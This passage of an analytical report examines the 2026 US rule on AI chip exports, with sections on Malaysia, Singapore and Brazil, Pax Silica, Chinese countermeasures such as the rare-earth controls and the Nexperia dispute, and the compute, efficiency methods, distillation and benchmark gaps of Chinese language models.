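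**Thailand**'s vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. **Indonesia** said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it was likely to affect investment.

**Brazil** has the best grounds for feeling singled out. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a data centre being built for ByteDance at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. A data centre for TikTok, which ByteDance owns, would be an awkward target because using chips to recommend videos is exempt from the data-centre licence, but using the same chips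 to train language models is not.

Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) describes rising tension between the US and Brazil over both chips and pressure on Brazilian farm exports, so it is impossible to isolate the chip rule's share of that tension.

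### What is known about data centre projects

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment. Because these approvals came before the rule, they indicate how much Malaysia could lose but don't measure any losses so far.

Investors reacted immediately, and shares in MN Holdings, one of several Malaysian companies tied to data centres, fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That figure is the day's low and is not adjusted for movements in the wider market, so it probably overstates the lasting loss.

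Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Projects that depend on Chinese customers may struggle to get loans. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. This looks like an upper limit, because the former manager also said that operators might have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. Losing half the capacity would therefore mean losing nearly all of those clients and finding no others.

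Some of that capacity was also never certain to be built. Operators signed electricity contracts early to lock in the price, knowing they could pay a penalty if the customers did not come. Cancelling such a contract costs a country less than cancelling a data centre under construction. The data-centre rule may barely affect sites that mainly serve social media, online shopping or non-Chinese customers, though these sites will still need country licences for new AI chips unless they have an American parent company.

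In Brazil the main risk so far is delay. The government plans to spend about R$1 billion on a public supercomputer that may need thousands of AI processors, and even with the money and a chosen supplier, it may have to wait for a US government decision. Operators everywhere are also waiting to see whether the terms change, since BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 2027. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance on the licences.

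### The advantage for American cloud companies

If a Brazilian company and Microsoft each wanted to build a data centre near São Paulo with the same Nvidia chips, the Brazilian company would need a country licence, while Microsoft would not as long as it sent BIS monthly reports. Both would need the data-centre licence to serve large Chinese customers, but for all other business Microsoft could promise its customers an opening date with more confidence.

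Washington has a security reason for the exemption, because it can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, and an American parent has more to lose by breaking US law. But the exemption in the 2026 rule also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors in all five countries. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had limited how much computing power American cloud companies could put in any one middle-group country.

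Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment" that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Queiroz makes a similar complaint about Brazil, whose tax scheme for data centres, Redata, was meant to attract investment but cannot remove the obstacle posed by US restrictions. These restrictions also undermine Brazil's plans for computing capacity under its own control, since a data centre in Brazil may have to follow US limits on whom it serves.

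Anwar is less troubled by the American presence and sees US companies as a source of bargaining power. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. A government in that position can dislike the rule but still want good relations with the companies the rule exempts.

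### Pax Silica

The US State Department set up Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to make supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals less reliant on China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed with the United States at the start. Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed, and the Netherlands signed in June 2026. Canada and Taiwan had taken part in meetings by then but had not signed.

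Members sign a non-binding declaration that they will cooperate on supply chains, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Membership lets them take part in discussions on these issues and perhaps improves their chance of American investment, but it does not guarantee them a supply of chips or exempt them from export licences.

Singapore was a founding signatory, but eleven months later BIS put it under the new country licence together with four countries that had not signed. Qatar and the Emirates also still need licences for advanced chips. Membership may have helped informally, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore to the list several times, according to a Semafor report that Stan cites. But Lutnick may have had other reasons. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel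 with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

If signing does not improve access to chips, other governments have less reason to sign and accept obligations. As of early December, Singapore had not left the coalition over the licence. Its request for "trusted access" suggests that it still hopes to negotiate the access that membership did not provide.

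### Whether restricted countries buy from China instead

Critics of the limits argue that countries unsure of their American supply will buy Chinese chips, and that the United States will then lose both the sales and its influence. *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, describes two dilemmas for South-East Asia, aligning with one power's technology and preventing illegal diversion. The critics' prediction can come true only if Chinese suppliers have chips to spare and buyers are willing to risk American displeasure.

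In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the statement within about a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Earlier that month, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere might break US export controls, because Huawei probably had them made with American technology. Buyers who turn to Huawei to avoid US chip limits may therefore still break US rules.

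Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was also offering AI chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. A US official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese customers wanted most of them. By comparison, the licences for G42 and Humain covered a total of 70,000 much more powerful chips.

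Chinese AI models have spread further than Chinese chips. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of an American model. A university in Abu Dhabi had built a reasoning model on Qwen two months earlier. But these are open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run on Nvidia chips. Singapore also did not need a country licence for those chips at the time, so price and performance in local languages are more likely reasons for its choice than a shortage caused by the controls.

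The reported responses to the November 2026 rule support the same conclusion. Governments asked for clarification, promised to police diversion or sought continued access to American chips, and none announced an order for Chinese ones. Three weeks is too short to rule out a shift to Chinese chips, since data centres take years to plan and governments may prefer to negotiate before they seek other suppliers.

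If Chinese AI chips spread in these countries, Chinese tenants may bring them in before host governments buy any. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 760 H100s in Johor could install Ascend processors in the same building, provided Huawei can spare them and the operator accepts the legal risk. This would be consistent with Anwar's insistence that Chinese companies remain free to invest in Malaysia.

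## Chinese countermeasures and their effect on third countries

China supplies materials and older chips that factories in partner countries need, so its retaliation against the United States can stop production in countries with no part in the dispute. Some Chinese measures apply only to American buyers but can raise prices for everyone else. Others require a licence for exports to any country, so German and Japanese factories have to wait for Beijing's approval, as American ones do.

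A car contains hundreds of simple chips. Some cost only a few cents, but a carmaker cannot finish the car without them. Switching suppliers can take months because carmakers test each component before they approve it.

### The ban on Micron

China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker, on March 31, 2023. On May 21, without publishing technical evidence, it declared that Micron's products posed serious network security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

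The timing suggests this was retaliation, though the regulator did not call it that. The US had restricted chip sales to China the previous October and put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on the Entity List in December, and Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking equipment on the day the review began. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic companies.

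In June 2023 Micron said that customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of this was at risk. Its revenue that financial year was $15.5 billion, so about $1.9 billion a year was at risk, though its actual losses may have been smaller.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered from the Chinese ban, but that it planned to keep selling to Chinese carmakers and phone manufacturers. The ban did little harm to third countries and gave Samsung and SK Hynix a chance to sell more, which is why the US asked South Korea to limit their sales.

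### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared cameras, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026). Antimony is used in batteries and other products. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and about 60% of its germanium.

Beijing announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium on July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on ASML's DUV machines. The requirements covered exports to all countries from August 1, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month. China added licence requirements for antimony in September 2024.

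On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone in another country who passed Chinese supplies on to American buyers. China was thereby claiming authority over companies abroad, as the US does with its foreign direct product rule.

Prices rose steeply outside China:

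- Antimony trioxide in Rotterdam rose 228% in 2024, to about $39,000 a tonne in late November, according to the price agency Argus.
- Gallium reached $595 a kilogram in December 2024, its highest price since 2011, as Bloomberg reported.
- Germanium rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, according to the Financial Times.

The controls do not explain all of the price increases. Antimony prices had already risen sharply before Beijing announced the licences, because mines were producing less and solar panel makers were buying more. European buyers also paid the higher prices, although the December 2024 ban named only the United States.

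Some third countries gained business from the ban. The US imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined, according to Reuters. Much of it was probably Chinese material rerouted through those two countries. The overall damage to the US economy was probably small. The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut US output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

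### The rare-earth licences of April and October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Adding small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keeps the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. On April 4, 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, whatever the destination.

These licences did far more harm to third countries than the earlier mineral controls. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, 74% less than a year before. Exports rose to 3,188 tonnes in June but were still 38% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. In early June the European association of car-parts makers said that several production lines had shut and that Beijing had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence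 applications.

On October 9, 2025, Beijing announced licence requirements for five more rare earths and for many products made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would need Chinese permission to export a covered product if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A German company, for example, could have needed a Chinese licence to ship a $10,000 component to South Korea if it contained $10 worth of those rare earths. Beijing also planned to review case by case any exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

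AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the October package covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Beijing suspended the package before its main foreign provisions took effect, so trade data cannot show how much harm it would have done. The April licences stayed in force.

### The US rule on half-owned companies

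Ten days before the October package, the United States had widened its own controls. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS closed this gap on September 29, 2025, with a rule that took effect immediately, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

The Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For example, a factory is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

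The rule also applied to subsidiaries in partner countries, including Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. BIS allowed some transactions with affiliates in friendly countries to continue until late November, so Nexperia did not immediately lose its American supplies.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

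On September 30, 2025, the day after the US rule came out, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The order forbade changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). No minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952.

The Dutch government's official reasons concerned Nexperia's management. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that the company's chips would become unavailable in an emergency. The minister later told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive had been moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

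An Amsterdam court separately found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run, Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reports. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers describe orders for up to $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai company that Zhang controlled, when Nexperia needed at most $80 million worth.

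The dates make it unlikely that the Dutch were simply reacting to the US rule. A government timeline published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, puts the decision in principle on September 25, four days before BIS issued the rule. Nexperia had also been discussing security concerns with officials since late 2023, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025).

But according to the court papers, American officials told Dutch diplomats at a meeting in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption from the Entity List. American pressure therefore gave the Dutch government another reason to act, even if the suspected transfers determined when it did so. It is unclear from the public record whether the government would have gone as far without that pressure.

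### The export block and the car plants

China's commerce ministry responded on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but it sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging. Chips made in Hamburg for European cars were therefore stuck in China.

*European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) described the supply worries in mid-October. Stoppages followed within two weeks. Honda halted production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and reduced output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the chip shortage would cut its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Bosch, the German car-parts maker, reduced working hours at plants in Germany and Portugal.

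Honda's loss equaled about half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Mexico and Portugal had no role in the dispute over Nexperia's management or in the US decision to widen the Entity List.

In late October, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant, saying that the plant had not paid for them. This became a second cause of the shortage, so China's export block alone cannot explain all the shortages that followed.

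Beijing began allowing exemptions for civilian customers in November, after Trump and Xi reached a truce. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) predicted on November 6 that chips would reach customers within days. On November 19, in a second update with the same title, the government announced that it had suspended its seven-week-old order in response to China's "show of goodwill". The Chinese pressure had partly worked, but the court's separate measures remained and Zhang did not get the company back.

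Nexperia stayed divided after the exports resumed. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025, though its revenue for the year held steady at $2.04 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) puts revenue without those units at $389 million in the third quarter of 2026. This was 9.3% more than in the previous quarter but about 24% below the 2025 quarterly average.

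Nexperia's Chinese side has been building its own supply of wafers. Its top executive said in August 2026 that it had gone from losing its European wafers to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The executive has an interest in the claim and made it at a product launch, and it does not show how many of the chips carmakers have approved. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

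Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the two halves may still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). The officials the court put in charge are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). If Washington reinstates the Affiliates Rule, it would not cover Nexperia once a majority stake had been sold to a buyer that is not on the Entity List.

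### The truce and its expiry

Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of an exchange of concessions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) notes that the Treasury Secretary, not BIS, first announced the suspension, in a television interview. The United States had traded an export control for Chinese concessions, which also included cracking down on the ingredients of fentanyl and buying soybeans.

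The truce did not lapse when the year ran out in November 2026, because both governments extended their main suspensions by two months.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Measures against 11 US firms on the unreliable entities list and 16 on the export control list | China | January 10, 2027 |
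| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | January 27, 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), another Reuters story, lists most of the Chinese measures, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) covers the minerals. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed trade by video the Friday before the first extensions.

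China also extended its suspension of sanctions on five American units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. Beijing had accused them of helping a US investigation into Chinese shipbuilding, which was unrelated to chips.

The pause never covered some restrictions. China still bans exports of goods with military uses to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026), and the US kept its restrictions on advanced chips. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. A manufacturer planning its 2027 production therefore had only about two months of certainty.

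### Which measures answered the chip controls

The events just before each measure give the best indication of what prompted it.

| Chinese measure | What came before | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Micron ban, May 2023 | US chip rules, YMTC listing, Japanese controls | Chip controls |
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Dutch controls, three days earlier | Chip controls |
| Mineral ban on the US, December 2024 | New BIS rules, one day earlier | Chip controls |
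| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | US tariffs, two days earlier | Tariffs |
| Nexperia export block, October 4, 2025 | Dutch order, four days earlier | Dutch intervention |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 9, 2025 | Affiliates Rule, ten days earlier | US export controls and other trade measures |

The timing of China's April 2025 licences suggests that they were retaliation for American tariffs. Beijing announced them on the same day as a 34% tariff on American goods, five days before Washington restricted Nvidia's H20. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) instead presents the licences as retaliation for American chip controls.

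The link to export controls is stronger for the October 2025 package. On October 12, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions, including the Affiliates Rule, in the weeks since the two sides' talks in Madrid. But the package was too elaborate to have been drafted in ten days, so Beijing had probably prepared much of it beforehand. It may have wanted something to bargain with before the summit.

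China also separated chip disputes from other disputes in later official statements. It tightened controls on drone parts in August 2026, and its commerce ministry attributed this to measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on November 17 the ministry threatened countermeasures explicitly over the new US rule on renting AI chips abroad. The ministry still extended the mineral suspension a week later.

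China might have used its hold on these materials even without the chip controls. It cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, long before the controls, during a dispute over a fishing boat. Its Export Control Law dates from 2020, and the 2025 tariffs would have given it a reason to use that law regardless of US chip policy. US practice probably influenced the form of the Chinese rules more than the decision to adopt them, since the 0.1% threshold closely resembles the way the United States claims authority over foreign products with American content.

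Critics can fairly blame the chip controls for China's mineral ban of December 2024. It is harder to blame the controls for the two episodes that stopped car plants, because the magnet shortage followed the tariffs and the Nexperia stoppages followed a Dutch decision influenced by American export policy among other factors.

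## Chinese language models built with limited computing power

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong language models since the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Critics of the controls conclude from this that good engineering can make up for missing chips. Whether they are right depends on how much computing power, or compute, these models used and how close they come to American models.

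### Where a language model uses compute

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, using billions of numbers called parameters. Pretraining is one long calculation on thousands of chips. It processes trillions of tokens of text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model tries each problem many times, software scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, training after pretraining took only 0.2% of the chip time. A year later, DeepSeek reported in its paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 that this stage used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

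Developers also need chips to test new ideas on small models before risking a full training run. Once a model is public, each answer it gives users also takes compute.

A chip shortage most disrupts a company's experiments and its service to users. A company with few chips can still train a model by running the training for longer, but customers won't wait for slow responses, and slow experiments delay every later decision. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than any single training run.

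Serving models and doing research also overlap more than they used to, because AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI's researchers each used agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days a day in October 2026, up from 0.5 in May, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). A laboratory that can't spare chips to run agents also loses research time.

### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

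DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the arithmetic. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers estimate training compute in FLOP, single operations on numbers with a fractional part, with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

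6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes to a prediction. The other four calculate how to adjust that parameter.

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and pretraining took just under two months.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
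| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Dividing the compute by the total chip time gives an average of about 327 trillion operations per second per chip. That is a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the same as the H100's. It is only about a sixth of the H800's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast and which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data.

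The widely quoted $5.6 million is therefore the rental price of one successful run. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as it used for this run.

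Commentators have also applied the figure to the wrong model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), for example, gives it as the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek later said that R1's additional training cost $294,000, which also excludes research costs.

By the same arithmetic, serving a model can quickly use more compute than training it. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter when serving, compared with 6 in training, so V3's training used as much compute as serving 44 trillion tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, handles more than 20 trillion tokens a week, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a venture investor's essay. If V3 handled all of that traffic, serving would take just over two weeks to use as much compute as training did.

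### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token because it is a "mixture of experts". Much of the network is divided into small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for each token would need 18 times the compute for the same text, but it would probably also be better, so the real saving is smaller.

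The router can send most tokens to the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, so the basic idea did not come from chip scarcity. The method reduces computation but needs plenty of memory and fast links between chips. That is a drawback under the US controls, which also restrict high-bandwidth memory. All 671 billion parameters must stay in memory, even though most are idle at any moment. At 8 bits each, they fill 671 gigabytes, which requires at least nine H800s.

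DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. A model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in a conversation so it can refer back to them. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This reduces the numbers stored per token in each layer from 32,768 to 576. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, at 16 bits per number, the attention memory takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

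That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because many developers already let parts of a model share keys and values, a technique Google researchers had published. Anyone who serves long conversations has a reason to save this memory, whether or not chips are scarce.

Low-precision arithmetic saves computing power most directly. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and the H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over months of training, so DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive calculations in higher precision. It described V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for a model of this size. But the method depends on hardware that Nvidia had already built into the chip, and American companies are now moving to 4-bit formats.

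The controls most clearly affected how the chips exchange data. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the 2022 rules, and a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that sends most of this data while the chips are calculating, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the transfers. It would have had less reason to do this with the H100's faster links.

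Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories make efficiency more central to their research than American ones do, "largely out of necessity". Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide some broader evidence for this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, which found that after the October 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. But ChatGPT came out the following month and made developers everywhere newly interested in running language models efficiently, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the shift the controls caused.

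American laboratories can use all of these methods because DeepSeek published them. Grogan argues that American laboratories already knew the main ones and that several came from American research. A laboratory with the same methods and more chips can train a larger model or run more experiments, so efficient methods narrow the gap only while competitors with more chips don't use them.

### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

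In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because the weaker model does not have to find good solutions by trial and error.

Training a model on another model's outputs is common and often uncontroversial. DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 models to help teach V3 to reason. American companies can do the same with their own models, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. The method is least useful to the leading developer, which has no stronger model to learn from.

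On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already described such campaigns, which Chan says used networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. In November, a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

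It is less clear how much distillation contributed. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked for signs of distillation in test scores. Since the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on a widely used index, despite having less compute. This could be due to distillation, but it could also be because catching up is easier than leading, or because developers were training for the kinds of tasks in the index.

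A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a stronger motive to distil American models, but copying would save them money even if chips were plentiful. Distillation matters for the critics' argument. If a Chinese model is good partly because it learned from an American one, some of its ability came from American computing power, and its small training budget understates the resources needed to produce it.

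### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators measure the gap in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes an index that gives heavy weight to programming and to agents that carry out long tasks. scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on both the Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes.

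Other measures compare scores directly. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers Stanford University's yearly AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure.

| Measure | Date | Chinese models behind by |
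|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford, from Caixin Global | Published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, from ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% |
| scaling01, Epoch's scale | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis scale | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
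| Artificial Analysis, from Huxiu | Late October 2026 | 12 points |
| Artificial Analysis, from Huxiu | Early December 2026 | 18 points |

Much of the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of test. Two estimates published within three weeks of each other in October differed widely. China Daily's figure was about 3%, while Artificial Analysis's was 12 points, or 21% of the leading model's score of 58. Easy tests hide differences because every good model does well on them. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% on one mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

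CAISI handles this by estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. In its formula, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks at which DeepSeek V4 succeeds half the time.

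The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate of eight months calls for some caution because CAISI belongs to the same department that enforces the chip controls. But CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch's long-run average.

Chinese models came closest to leading American models in mid-2026. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a ranking for programming agents in June. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index a day after its release, but it was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, tested this ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind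 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The gap then widened from 12 points to 18 between late October and early December. The best American score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 58 to 65, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47, which MiniMax-M4 also reached on December 3. These scores all come from the same version of the index. The gap in January was 4 points, but on an older version with fewer private questions, so the rise from 4 to 18 exaggerates the change over the year.

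scaling01 had suggested in July that American companies were holding back their strongest models and that Kimi K3 would look less impressive once they released them, which is consistent with what happened in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned late that month of a lag of up to nine months and linked it to export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

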